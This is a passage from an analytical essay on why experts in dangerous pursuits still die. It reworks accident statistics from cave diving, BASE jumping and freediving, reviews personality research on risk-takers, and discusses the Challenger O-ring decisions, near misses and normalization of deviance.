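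A diver who swims in for 30 minutes under the rule of thirds has 60 minutes of gas left for a 30-minute exit. Half an hour lost in clouds of silt uses up the whole reserve, and a frightened diver uses it up sooner by breathing faster. Potts and colleagues suggest that solo divers and pairs consider whether a third is enough to hold in reserve. An expert can therefore follow the standard precaution exactly and still have too little reserve gas for a difficult cave.

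Other mistakes were possible only with advanced equipment or far inside a cave. At least four trained divers had seizures after breathing from the wrong cylinder, which held an oxygen-rich mixture meant for shallower water. Two others swam further into the cave, apparently because they didn't trust the guideline arrows that point to the nearest exit, while their companions followed the arrows and survived.

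### A rising share of trained victims

Yearly cave-diving deaths in the United States fell from eight to fewer than three over the three decades that Potts and colleagues studied. From the first 15 years to the second, deaths of untrained divers dropped from 66 to 23, while deaths of trained divers rose from 30 to 37. Trained divers' share of the deaths rose from 31% to 62%.

Bozanic, a cave diver and accident analyst, had noticed this trend earlier. In *Cave Divers Are Mortal!* (2005), he found that people with some training in cave diving, or in diving near cave entrances, made up about 5% of victims from 1973 to 1987 and nearly 30% from 1988 to 2004. He called the statistics "alarming" and suggested causes including complacency among frequent divers, skills lost by people who dive only on holiday, ageing and new equipment. But he also pointed out that more people were taking courses and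 that some caves had closed to untrained divers.

Those last two changes could raise the trained share even while trained divers became safer. In this invented example, the risk to each trained diver halves:

| | Early period | Late period |
|---|---|---|
| Trained divers | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Deaths among them | 10 (1 in 100) | 20 (1 in 200) |
| Untrained divers | 2,000 | 400 |
| Deaths among them | 40 (1 in 50) | 8 (1 in 50) |
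| Trained share of deaths | 20% | 71% |

Training protects people in both periods and total deaths fall from 50 to 28, yet the trained share more than triples. The ratio of trained to untrained deaths is

**(trained divers ÷ untrained divers) × (risk per trained diver ÷ risk per untrained diver)**

In the American data, this ratio rose about three and a half times, from 30:66 to 37:23. Without a count of divers, we can't tell how much each factor contributed to the rise.

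The number of deaths among trained divers is more informative than their share of all deaths. The number rose by 23%, which could easily be chance with so few deaths. If trained divers made over 23% more dives in the later period, their risk per dive fell. An increase that large seems likely, since Bozanic reports that many people who would once have gone in untrained now take a course first. These newcomers may also be less committed than the earlier trained divers, which would raise the group's average risk without anybody becoming less careful.

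None of this proves that the courses worked. Potts and colleagues think that more training and restricted access may explain the fall in total deaths, but call this somewhat speculative without knowing the number of divers or dives. Australia restricted its popular caves to trained divers after a series of deaths, and cave-diving deaths there almost stopped, according to Buzzacott and colleagues. Training and restricted access were introduced at about the same time, so their effects can't be separated in the Australian record.

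### Deaths per dive in Britain

The Cave Diving Group's *A Quantitative Analysis of Fatal British Cave Diving Incidents* covers nine deaths from 1980 to 2005. It estimates that divers made 29,578 dives in that time, which is one death per 3,286 dives.

The estimate for 2005 is 429 dives. Divers reported 335 in the group's newsletters, which the analysis assumes was 78% of the true number. The total for the previous 25 years, 29,149 dives, comes from a companion article.

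Either the sport changed abruptly or these estimates are unreliable. The earlier total averages 1,166 dives a year, so diving in 2005 would have fallen to little more than a third of its usual level. The analysis also adds a flat 270 dives a year for new divers, which would put their share at 63% of dives in 2005, compared with 23% before.

The analysis concludes that a qualified diver is 25 times more likely to survive a dive than an unqualified one. Since nearly everyone survives, it should say that the unqualified diver is 25 times more likely to die. The ratio compares one death in 28,438 dives for qualified divers with one in 1,125 for unqualified divers, from 1981 to 2005. But the 28,438 dives include 6,750 by unqualified divers. Without those, the qualified divers' rate is one in 21,688 and the ratio drops to 19.

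The ratio also depends on leaving out 1980, when a qualified diver died. The analysis excludes that year because divers handled their guidelines better afterwards. With 1980 included, the ratio is 11. Also counting every diver with more than 45 dives as experienced, qualified or not, lowers it to about 6.

Experienced divers were safer per dive by all of these measures, even though they probably did many of the harder dives. At the lowest ratio, a newcomer's first 45 dives carry about a 3.8% chance of death, the same as roughly 290 dives by an experienced diver. An enthusiast could make 290 dives in a few years, so a much lower risk per dive does not necessarily mean a lower risk over a career.

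The group claims that experienced divers had become 39 times safer since 1957–1978. In those years, three experienced and three inexperienced divers died in 4,338 dives. Nobody had recorded how many dives each kind of diver made, so the analysis assumes half each, which gives one death in 723 dives for both. It gets the 39-fold improvement by comparing this rate with the flawed figure of one in 28,438. With the corrected denominator, the improvement is 30-fold, and with 1980 included it is about 16-fold.

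The rate for 1981 to 2005 is based on a single qualified diver's death, in March 2005. If the study had ended in 2004, the rate would have been zero. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement if the dive counts are roughly right, but one death is too few to show whether the true improvement was five-fold or fifty-fold.

The accounts of the deaths resemble the American pattern. One inexperienced diver panicked after getting tangled in a line 100 metres from the entrance. Searchers found another dead on the line near the entrance, with air still available. Both qualified divers had trouble with their lines and ran out of air, one in a complicated area with poor visibility and the other on a project to revisit a low, silty cave. But another experienced diver drowned on a routine dive, 14 metres from the surface, and tests found nothing wrong with his equipment.

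### BASE jumping

The usual figure for deaths per BASE jump comes from a single site, the Kjerag massif in Norway. In 2007, Søreide and colleagues reported 0.4 deaths per 1,000 jumps there, or one in 2,500. If every jump carried that risk, someone who made 250 jumps would have about a 10% chance of dying. But the medical review *Injuries in extreme sports* notes that the study lacked information on the jumpers' experience, so the study couldn't show whether experienced jumpers were safer.

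*Comparison of the Personality Traits of Male and Female BASE Jumpers* also cites a yearly risk of death of 1.7% per participant. This figure probably comes from 12 deaths in 2002 among an estimated 700 jumpers, which a running club, Dark Peak Fell Runners, reports in a summary. The yearly and per-jump figures agree if the average jumper made about 43 jumps a year, which is plausible but doesn't confirm either figure.

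Estimates of the number of BASE jumpers vary too much to establish the yearly risk. A conference report, Healio's *Most BASE jumping injuries found to be severe* (2014), describes 102 jumpers as about 10% of the world's total, which implies roughly 1,000. *Injuries in extreme sports* puts the number at around 3,000.

Bouchat and Brymer (2019), in *BASE Jumping Fatalities Between 2007 and 2017*, counted 223 deaths worldwide, or about 20 a year. That is a yearly risk of 2% if there were 1,000 jumpers and 0.7% if there were 3,000.

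BASE jumping deaths have become more frequent. Westman, Rosén and colleagues (2008), in *Parachuting from fixed objects*, analysed 106 fatal accidents from 1981 to 2006, about four a year. *Timing of fatal BASE jumping incidents*, which covers incidents up to 2018, reports that the yearly number of deaths has risen consistently since 2001.

Jumping has become more common too. *BASE Jumping in the Lauterbrunnen Valley* (Brodmann Maeder, Andenmatten and colleagues, 2023) covers a decade of accidents in that Swiss valley, where unofficial estimates put the number of jumps at about 5,000 a year in the early 2000s and 20,000 in 2016. If jumping had quadrupled everywhere, deaths per jump would have fallen, since deaths rose only from 12 in 2002 to about 20 a year. But one popular valley is a poor guide to the rest of the world, and 2002 may have been an unusual year.

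The kind of jumping has also changed. Wingsuits, which have fabric between the arms and legs, let a jumper glide away from a cliff, but some jumpers use them to fly close to the rock. *Base jumping and wingsuits*, a post on the emergency-medicine blog LITFL, summarises a study by Mei-Dan and colleagues of 180 BASE deaths, 39 of them in wingsuits. Wingsuits were involved in 16% of the deaths from 2002 to 2007 and 49% from 2008 to 2011. In Bouchat and Brymer's data, the share was 61%.

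Most of the wingsuit victims were experienced jumpers, according to the summary, but there is little evidence for this. Only eight of the 39 records gave the number of earlier jumps. The average was 26, the highest was 92, and two people died on their first wingsuit jump. The other victims' experience had to be inferred from descriptions of the accidents. Someone with years of ordinary BASE jumps could still be nearly a beginner in a wingsuit, so some of the victims described as experienced may have died while learning a new skill.

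Bouchat and Brymer found that the most common human factor, present in 64% of cases, was opening the parachute too low or not at all. This could be a loss of control, a misjudgment of height or a deliberate choice to fly for longer, and only the deliberate choice would clearly be a lack of caution.

Experienced jumpers also disagree about how to interpret a fall in deaths. Fewer wingsuit jumpers died in 2017 than in 2016. National Geographic (2019) quotes one view that people seemed to be making fewer jumps in the Alps. Matt Gerdes, a wingsuit pilot and designer, disagreed that the deaths of 2016 had put people off. He pointed to rising wingsuit sales and attributed the low number of deaths to three weeks of bad weather in the busiest part of the season. Either explanation could account for the fall even if jumpers were no more careful than before.

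### Freediving in and out of competition

Freedivers have died both with rescuers beside them and with almost no protection. In competition, a freediver announces a target depth and follows a weighted line, while safety divers and medical staff stand by. Nicholas Mevoli, a 32-year-old American, died at a contest in the Bahamas in November 2013 after attempting 72 metres without fins. He hesitated at about 68 metres, then continued down. He surfaced unaided but soon lost consciousness. His lungs had been injured, and the medical team couldn't save him.

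Natalia Molchanova, a Russian freediver who held dozens of records and had dived beyond 100 metres in competition, disappeared off the Spanish island of Formentera in August 2015. She was giving a private lesson and disappeared during a dive of around 40 metres, which was easy by her standards. Nobody found her body, so the cause remains unknown.

Mevoli's death looks more like the result of attempting a dive at the limit of his ability, and his decision to continue suggests that he gave up too little for safety. Safety divers can bring up someone who blacks out, but they can't undo a lung injury. Molchanova's last dive was well within her ability, but she had far less help available if something went wrong, and a blackout without a rescuer can kill even on an easy dive.

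Two deaths are too few to show how much safer supervised diving is. Competition dives are recorded, but most recreational freedives are not, so the recreational death rate is unknown. A broad count of deaths outside competition can't replace that rate. *Snorkelling and Breath-Hold Diving Fatalities in Australia* (Lippmann, 2025) covers 317 deaths from 2000 to 2021. The victims' median age was 48, two thirds were overweight or obese, and almost half had health conditions that could have contributed. Many were presumably ordinary snorkellers, so a comparison with competitive freedivers would reflect differences in age and health more than in supervision.

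## Sensation seeking and who becomes an expert in a dangerous pursuit

According to the self-selection hypothesis, people who already accept more risk are more likely to take up a dangerous pursuit, practise it often and carry on after a bad scare, so more of them become experts. On this account, skill itself doesn't make them bolder. In most other explanations of experts' deaths, people change as they gain skill. They grow overconfident, use up their margin of safety, or move on to deeper caves and harder mountains.

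A course that teaches skill could lead careful beginners into danger if skill makes people bolder, but not if experts are bold simply because bold people outlast careful ones.

### Zuckerman's scale

Psychologists usually study this appetite for risk as sensation seeking, a trait that the American psychologist Marvin Zuckerman described in the 1960s. Sensation seekers look for varied, new, complex and intense experiences, and accept physical, social, legal and financial risks to have them rather than seeking risk for its own sake. Zuckerman theorized that everyone has a level of arousal at which they feel best, and that high sensation seekers fall short of theirs in ordinary life.

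The most widely used version of his questionnaire, from 1978, has 40 items in four groups of ten. The groups measure thrill and adventure seeking (the desire for risky sports), experience seeking (travel and an unconventional life), disinhibition (drinking, parties and sexual variety) and boredom susceptibility (a dislike of routine).

Barlow (2012), in *The motives for participation in high-risk sport*, points out that seven of the items on the sensation-seeking scale are about sport. One is "I often wish I could be a mountain climber", so it is unsurprising that mountain climbers score high. The scale also measures what people would like to do rather than why they do it. Barlow cites an estimate that it accounts for only about 10% of the variation in risk-taking behaviour.

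### Climbers and jumpers compared with other people

Breivik (1996), in *Personality, sensation seeking and risk-taking among Everest climbers*, tested the seven members of a 1985 Norwegian Everest expedition, six of whom reached the summit. He compared them with 38 elite Norwegian climbers, 43 sports students and 26 military recruits. The Everest climbers had very high scores for thrill and adventure seeking, experience seeking and boredom susceptibility. The last two have little to do with sport, so Barlow's objection can't explain the whole result. The Everest climbers were also more willing than the students to take physical, economic, and political or military risks, but not social or intellectual ones.

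The expedition's scores were generally more extreme than those of the other elite climbers. This could be because each step up in the sport filters out more of the cautious people. It could also be because hard climbing makes people bolder, and seven members of one expedition may simply have been unusual.

Larger collections of studies also show personality differences between people in dangerous sports and others. *Personality traits of high-risk sport participants* (McEwan, Boudreau and colleagues, 2019) combined 149 effect sizes from 39 articles. People in high-risk sports scored higher on sensation seeking, extraversion and impulsivity than people in low-risk sports or none, and lower on neuroticism and sensitivity to punishment. *The psychology of mountaineering* (Jackman, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) found that mountaineers scored higher on sensation seeking in all six comparisons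 with low-risk groups, though the samples had only 7 to 39 mountaineers.

Erik Monasterio, a New Zealand psychiatrist and mountaineer, used a different questionnaire, which measures temperament and character without relying on a taste for particular sports. It includes novelty seeking, which he describes in an essay for the climbing magazine Alpinist as essentially the same as sensation seeking. It also measures harm avoidance, a tendency to be fearful, pessimistic and easily tired. Monasterio and Cloninger (2019), in *Self-Transcendence in Mountaineering and BASE Jumping*, give average scores for 47 climbers, 68 BASE jumpers and 181 people from the general population. The effect sizes in brackets, calculated from those averages, are differences from the general population in standard deviations:

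| Trait | General population | Climbers | BASE jumpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty seeking | 19.0 | 21.4 (+0.42) | 22.8 (+0.66) |
| Harm avoidance | 12.4 | 9.1 (−0.51) | 7.9 (−0.67) |
| Self-directedness | 32.0 | 35.5 (+0.53) | 33.4 (+0.20) |
| Self-transcendence | 18.7 | 11.2 (−1.17) | 12.7 (−0.92) |

These differences in novelty seeking and harm avoidance are moderate. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen climber would score higher on novelty seeking than a randomly chosen member of the public about 62% of the time, and a randomly chosen BASE jumper about 68% of the time. The largest gap is in self-transcendence, which covers spirituality and a sense of belonging to something greater than oneself and has no obvious connection with risk. The climbers' high scores for self-directedness are not evidence of recklessness, because self-directed people are responsible and purposeful.

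Temperament also varied widely between individuals. Of 98 BASE jumpers, 36 had the "adventurous" temperament that Monasterio and Cloninger consider typical, but 34 scored low on novelty seeking and 22 scored high on harm avoidance, so a fearful temperament evidently doesn't deter everyone.

Less extreme forms of climbing may attract different people. *Recreational climbers are more conscientious than recreational athletes* reports no difference between climbers and other athletes on four of the five main personality traits. The climbers were about 0.4 standard deviations more conscientious, but the p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence because five traits were tested.

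These comparisons show that people in dangerous sports tend to be somewhat bolder than other people. They don't show whether the bolder beginners become the experts, because testing that requires studying beginners. The climbers in Monasterio and Cloninger's table were already experts, since 95% had climbed for more than five years. The BASE jumpers typically had six years' experience and more than 250 jumps. The two groups' scores could reflect what they were like when they started, the effect of years in the sport, or both.

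### Thrills and control

Sensation seeking also fits some dangerous pursuits better than others. A skydive lasts a few minutes, while a mountaineering expedition can involve weeks of carrying loads and waiting for the weather, so it seems a poor choice for people who dislike boredom. Barlow mentions a climber who spent five days lying under a boulder during a storm in Patagonia.

*Great expectations* (Barlow, Woodman and Hardy, 2013) introduced a questionnaire about motives that covers sensation seeking, emotion regulation (control over one's feelings) and agency (a sense of being in charge of one's life). Skydiving was strongly associated with sensation seeking, while mountaineering was strongly associated with emotion regulation and agency but not with sensation seeking. In two of the studies, mountaineers felt more agency during their sport than a low-risk comparison group did, by 0.73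 and 0.76 standard deviations according to Jackman and colleagues.

This doesn't fit well with Breivik's Everest climbers, who were unusually prone to boredom. They may have disliked the routine of ordinary life more than they disliked waiting in a tent, or a sample of seven may be too small to represent mountaineers well.

Motives vary even among people who ski on the same kind of snow. In *Who is involved in avalanche accidents?*, Zweifel, Techel and Björk surveyed people who travel in avalanche terrain in Switzerland and elsewhere. An adrenaline rush on the way down motivated 53% of off-piste skiers but 21% of backcountry skiers, who climb the mountain before skiing down it. Reaching a summit motivated 22% of off-piste skiers and 66% of backcountry skiers. Ewert, Gilbertson and colleagues found that motives differed by activity, sex and level of experience among 801 rock climbers, kayakers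 and canoeists.

If people take up different pursuits for different reasons, self-selection may not always favour the reckless. A climber who wants to feel in control has a reason to manage danger well, while a wingsuit jumper who wants intensity has a reason to fly closer to the rock. This is conjecture, because *Great expectations* covers motives but not accidents.

Confidence may matter as well as temperament. In 2008, Llewellyn and Sanchez reported that rock climbers who were more confident in their own ability took on harder climbs and more calculated risks. This looks more like matching routes to what they thought they could do than seeking thrills. But climbing hard routes successfully also builds confidence, so the result doesn't show which came first.

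### The New Zealand climbers

Monasterio also followed a group of committed climbers to see how many would have accidents (*Accident and fatality characteristics in a population of mountain climbers in New Zealand*, 2005). He handed out 60 questionnaires and got 49 back. Of those who replied, 44 were men and 44 had climbed for more than five years. Twenty-three had already had an accident that needed medical help, and almost all had climbed at least twice in conditions they considered high-risk.

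Four years later, Monasterio traced 46 of them. Four of the original 49 (8.2%) had died climbing. Avalanches killed two, one slipped and fell several hundred metres, and one died in a fall while climbing alone. With so few deaths, the true four-year risk for climbers like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. Monasterio did not record how often they climbed, so we can't work out their risk per outing.

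All four victims had more than five years' experience and two were qualified guides, so Monasterio concludes that inexperience did not appear to be the cause. But nearly everyone else in the group also had more than five years' experience. If the four deaths had occurred at random among the 49 climbers, all four victims would have had that much experience about 64% of the time. The deaths are good evidence that committed mountaineering is dangerous, but almost no evidence about whether experience makes it more or less so.

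The 47 climbers in the personality table were probably mostly the same people, since the New Zealand group filled in the same questionnaire. They had gone on climbing even though nearly half had been hurt. Monasterio acknowledges that the group may have lacked both cautious climbers who had given up after a fright and impulsive ones who had died early.

By the end of the study, seven of the 46 climbers traced had retired and four had died climbing, a loss of almost a quarter in four years. At that rate, a survivor effect could considerably change a group's average attitude to risk within a decade.

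### Experience and willingness in the Swiss survey

In the summer of 2012, 570 people answered a survey by Zweifel and colleagues, distributed through mountain websites, Facebook and mailing lists. They rated their own backcountry experience and their willingness to take risks. People who reported more experience also reported more willingness to take risks, and chance is very unlikely to explain the pattern (p < 0.001). This seems at first to show that experience makes people bolder, and Zweifel and colleagues attribute it to risk compensation.

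The survey can't distinguish this from self-selection because it questioned each person only once. Suppose that 1,000 people take up backcountry skiing, and that 300 of them are willing to take high risks. Ten years later, 60% of those 300 are still skiing, but only 20% of the other 700. That leaves 180 bold skiers and 140 careful ones, so the bold share has risen from 30% to 56% although nobody's attitude has changed. (These numbers are invented.)

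Deaths have the opposite effect. If 60 of the 180 bold skiers had died, the bold share would be only 46%. It would also fall if bold skiers quit after a close call. Because surveys can't include skiers who have died, the Swiss results may understate how bold the people who became experienced were to begin with.

We can write the problem as an equation:

**risk a person accepts = disposition + b × skill**

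Disposition is how much risk a person would accept without any skill. It differs between people but stays constant for each person. The number b is how much more risk the same person accepts for each unit of skill gained. If only self-selection is at work, b is zero. It is positive if skill makes people bolder and negative if skill makes them more careful.

A survey taken once combines the effect of skill on a person's risk-taking with any difference in disposition between more and less skilled people. Skilled people will be bolder by disposition if bold people practise more and stay longer, and more cautious if bold people die or frighten themselves into quitting. A survey could therefore find no link between skill and risk-taking even though skill was making everybody bolder, if enough of the boldest people had died or quit.

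Other characteristics can also link experience to risk-taking. Men in the survey were more willing to take risks than women, so if they also claimed more experience, that would account for part of the pattern. People rated themselves on both questions, so those who like to think of themselves as bold may also like to see themselves as experienced.

In the survey, 10% of the quarter of respondents with the fewest lifetime backcountry days had been caught in an avalanche, compared with 43% of the quarter with the most. These figures don't settle the matter, because more days bring more chances of being caught. If every day carried the same risk, the most experienced quarter would need about five times as many days as the least experienced to produce this difference. They probably had more than that, in which case their risk per day was lower.

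### Following the same people

A researcher could separate b from k by following beginners as they improve, as in the study that would explain the private pilots' peak. The main addition would be measuring their attitude to risk before their first lesson and again every season. Comparing each person with their earlier self would remove differences in disposition between people, and the first measurement would show whether those who later quit or died were bolder from the start.

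Ageing complicates this, because people also get older as they gain skill. Monasterio told a Christchurch newspaper that most mountaineers cut back or stop when they start a family. To separate the effect of skill from those of age and family life, researchers would need to compare people of similar age and family circumstances who improve at different speeds.

Genes offer another way to test the direction of cause, since practice can't change them. *A comparison of genetic variants between proficient low- and high-risk sport participants* tested 141 athletes from high-risk sports and 132 from low-risk ones at 33 places in 14 genes. Variants of two genes were associated with high-risk sport, one of them with a p-value of 0.004. But 33 independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about one time in eight. The result is too weak to show that people are born risk-takers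 rather than becoming so through experience.

Few studies of mountaineers have lasted long enough to test whether skill changes people. Of the 69 that Jackman and colleagues reviewed, 30 collected data over time, but only seven did so for more than 90 days. Much of this work tracked mood, mental health or mental performance during an expedition, which is too short for a climber's skill to change much. Monasterio's study lasted four years, but its follow-up recorded accidents and deaths and took no new measurements of personality or skill.

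The review's evidence on how attitudes change with experience comes from interviews. Experienced mountaineers said they had come to climb more safely, which would make b negative. They may be right about themselves, but climbers who grew bolder and died as a result could not be interviewed, so such accounts probably overstate how often experience makes people more cautious.

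## Learning from repeated success: near misses and the normalization of deviance

Mountaineers who say experience has made them safer are judging from records almost entirely of successes, which contain little information about rare disasters.

As with the Himalayan climbers, the chance of taking a risk n times without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of an accident each time. For a 1-in-1,000 hazard and 200 repetitions, this is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 0.82, so 82% of people who take the risk 200 times never have an accident. A person would have to take it 693 times for an accident to become more likely than not. Even if the hazard were 1 in 100, 13% of people would get away with a shortcut 200 times, and they may feel that they have tested it thoroughly.

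### Decisions from experience

People who learn the odds by trial tend to act as if rare events were rarer than they are. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 Israeli students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the probabilities. The others saw two buttons, each of which drew a random result from one of the gambles, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money.

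The choice most like a safety decision was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average (3 points against 3.2), and 64% of the students who had read the odds accepted it, compared with only 28% of those who had pressed the buttons.

One reason is that the second group didn't press the buttons much. The median was 15 presses, or about seven for each button, and in 78% of cases students saw the rare result less often than its probability implied. Small samples usually err in this direction. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, they should see two losses on average, but about 392 will see one or none and about 323 will see three or more. When the rare result was the bad one, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option containing it 92% of the time, compared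 with 50% for those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

In 2006, Fox and Hadar argued that these unlucky samples could explain the whole effect. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even when their samples are taken into account. Pooling many people's records should fix most of the problem if Fox and Hadar are right, but if Barron and Ursino are right, people may still neglect a rare accident that appears in the records. The stakes in the 2004 experiment were tiny, since a loss of 32 points cost 64 cents, and the students could sample the bad result without consequence, which is impossible with an avalanche.

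### The O-ring record

Organisations with engineers, records and review boards can also draw false comfort from success. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It means gradually accepting a departure from a safety standard because the departure has not yet caused an accident.

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, which were made by Morton Thiokol and managed by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a main seal and a backup, and the designers did not expect hot gas to touch either. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces what happened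 when hot gas reached them.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have closed | A Marshall engineer called making no change "unacceptable", but NASA kept the design |
| November 1981 (2nd flight) | Gas eroded a main O-ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests convinced Marshall that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | NASA stopped classifying the joint as redundant, then waived its rule requiring a backup |
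| February 1984 (10th flight) | Two main rings eroded | Marshall recorded that this was "not a constraint to future launches" |
| January 1985 (15th flight) | Soot got past main rings and heat reached a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable" |
| April 1985 (17th flight) | A main ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its backup eroded too | Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
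| January 1986 | Five days before the launch, staff recorded the problem as closed | Managers later said that this entry was a mistake |

Each decision to launch had a reason. In 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5%. When a ring lost 0.171 inches the next year, engineers concluded that the limit applied only to rings that had sealed. This one had never sealed, and they thought the leak check before launch had missed the fault because it used too little pressure. They raised the test pressure for that type of joint, as they had already done for the others.

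The stronger leak check blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and the holes let through jets of hot gas. One of the first nine flights had shown damage in the field joints, which connect the segments of a booster. After the test pressure went up, six of the next 15 did. (The Commission's text puts the share at over half, but its table shows six.) Both NASA and Thiokol knew that the check could cause erosion, and accepted this to be sure the joint passed.

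At each review, managers asked whether the latest damage was within their previous experience, so each flight that returned safely with worse damage than before widened the range they would accept. Reviewers at headquarters accepted the January 1985 damage partly on the grounds that the joint had "redundancy", although NASA had officially decided two years earlier that it didn't.

Vaughan describes a repeating sequence in which engineers notice a sign of danger, formally acknowledge it, review the evidence, formally accept the risk and launch. She argues that the managers were following NASA's rules, which allowed waivers, and did not think they were gambling with lives. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission judged managers more harshly, concluding that they had known or should have known that the joints were hazardous. If Vaughan is right, punishing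 people who break rules would do little to prevent such an accident.

On the night before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, the managers also made the mistake of looking only at the temperatures of the flights that had suffered damage, and they saw no pattern. By the Rogers Commission's count, all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. The second figure should be three of 19, because one of those 20 flights lost its boosters at sea. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250.

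### What 24 safe flights can show

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The highest failure rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is 11.7% per flight, because at that rate a run of 24 successes would happen about one time in 20 ((1 − 0.117)²⁴ ≈ 0.05).

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, found that people at NASA disagreed enormously about the true figure. According to Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The flight record could hardly distinguish between them:

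| Chance of failure per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100 would take 299 safe flights in a row, and ruling out a rate above the managers' figure would take about 300,000, or one a day for over 800 years.

The records of other rockets provided better evidence. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets were unmanned, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011 and lost its crew on two of them, about 1 in 68. If the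 managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more crews would have been about one in a million.

The upper limit of 12% also assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones. *Challenger*'s joints were at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight, so the earlier safe flights were even weaker evidence that this launch would be safe.

A safe flight with a damaged ring can be evidence of danger. In an example with invented numbers, a joint design is equally likely to be bad, failing on one flight in 10, or good, failing on one in 1,000. Rings erode on 60% of flights with the bad design and 10% with the good one. An analyst who considers only that the shuttle returned safely will lower the probability of a bad design from 50% to 47%, but one who also considers the erosion will raise it to 84%.

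Feynman objected to managers who treated the erosion as reassuring. One ring had eroded by a third of its radius, and in a test a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so the managers claimed "a safety factor of three". He compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Engineers did not design the beam to crack, so the crack means the design has failed.

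### How people judge near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but by luck did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and their ratings of both differed significantly from those of the manager who had failed.

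Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect people's own choices. In one experiment, everyone received data on how often a failure occurred, but only one group read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Someone could therefore judge the probability accurately and still take more risk after a near miss.

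The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen. On PreventionWeb, the researchers give the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. The owner could take this as proof that mudslides are a serious threat or that they aren't worth worrying about.

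Airlines learn from some near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, analysed American carriers from 1990 to 2007, comparing each airline with its own record at other times. Airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. A general trend towards safer flying should have produced an improvement after both kinds of near miss, so the difference is some evidence that airlines were learning.

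Airlines already collect a great many reports, but this is evidently not enough. Most flight safety investigators spend their time on minor incidents and near misses rather than crashes, according to Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management*. In *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), Madsen recommends looking for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now treats as normal because they are so common. Skipped cockpit checks could easily come to be treated this way.

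A fall in reported near misses can also mislead, because people may have stopped reporting them even though the work is no safer. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes Madsen's research, which found that NASA was better at recording near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The shuttle *Columbia*, whose crew died in 2003, launched when people were reporting few near misses.

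NASA engineers learned from failures of the shuttle's main engines. The engines failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on test stands, and engineers studied each fault and tried to fix it. Feynman reports that 13 of the failures came in the first half of that time and only three in the second.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

Luck can explain why people keep using a shortcut, but not why they keep looking for new ones. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed an explanation in 1997. In his model, people have some freedom in how they do a job, within three limits: the organisation must stay in business, the workload must be manageable, and the system must be safe. Managers push for lower costs, which keeps the organisation away from the financial limit, and workers look for easier methods, which keeps them away from the workload limit. Unless something counteracts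 them, both pressures move the work towards the safety limit.

Workers see what a shortcut saves right away, but they may not see the safety limit until someone crosses it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shortcut saves ten minutes and raises the chance of an accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 uses, a worker has saved 167 hours, and about nine in ten such workers have had no accident. Backup systems make the limit even harder to see, because one layer can fail without visible harm. On the shuttle's 17th flight, for example, the main ring failed completely but the backup held.

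The O-ring paperwork shows both pressures on a small scale. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the erosion problem, although a task force was still trying to solve it. Closing it would have ended the need to discuss it before every flight. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the Rogers Commission that he did so because he was asked to.

Rasmussen thought safety campaigns alone would have to push against these pressures forever, and preferred to make the limit visible and give people room to recover after crossing it. His model is hard to test because it predicts the direction of drift but not its speed, or how close an organisation is to an accident. It would become doubtful if organisations under heavy pressure to cut costs departed from their safety standards no more often than others.

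### The *Titan* submersible

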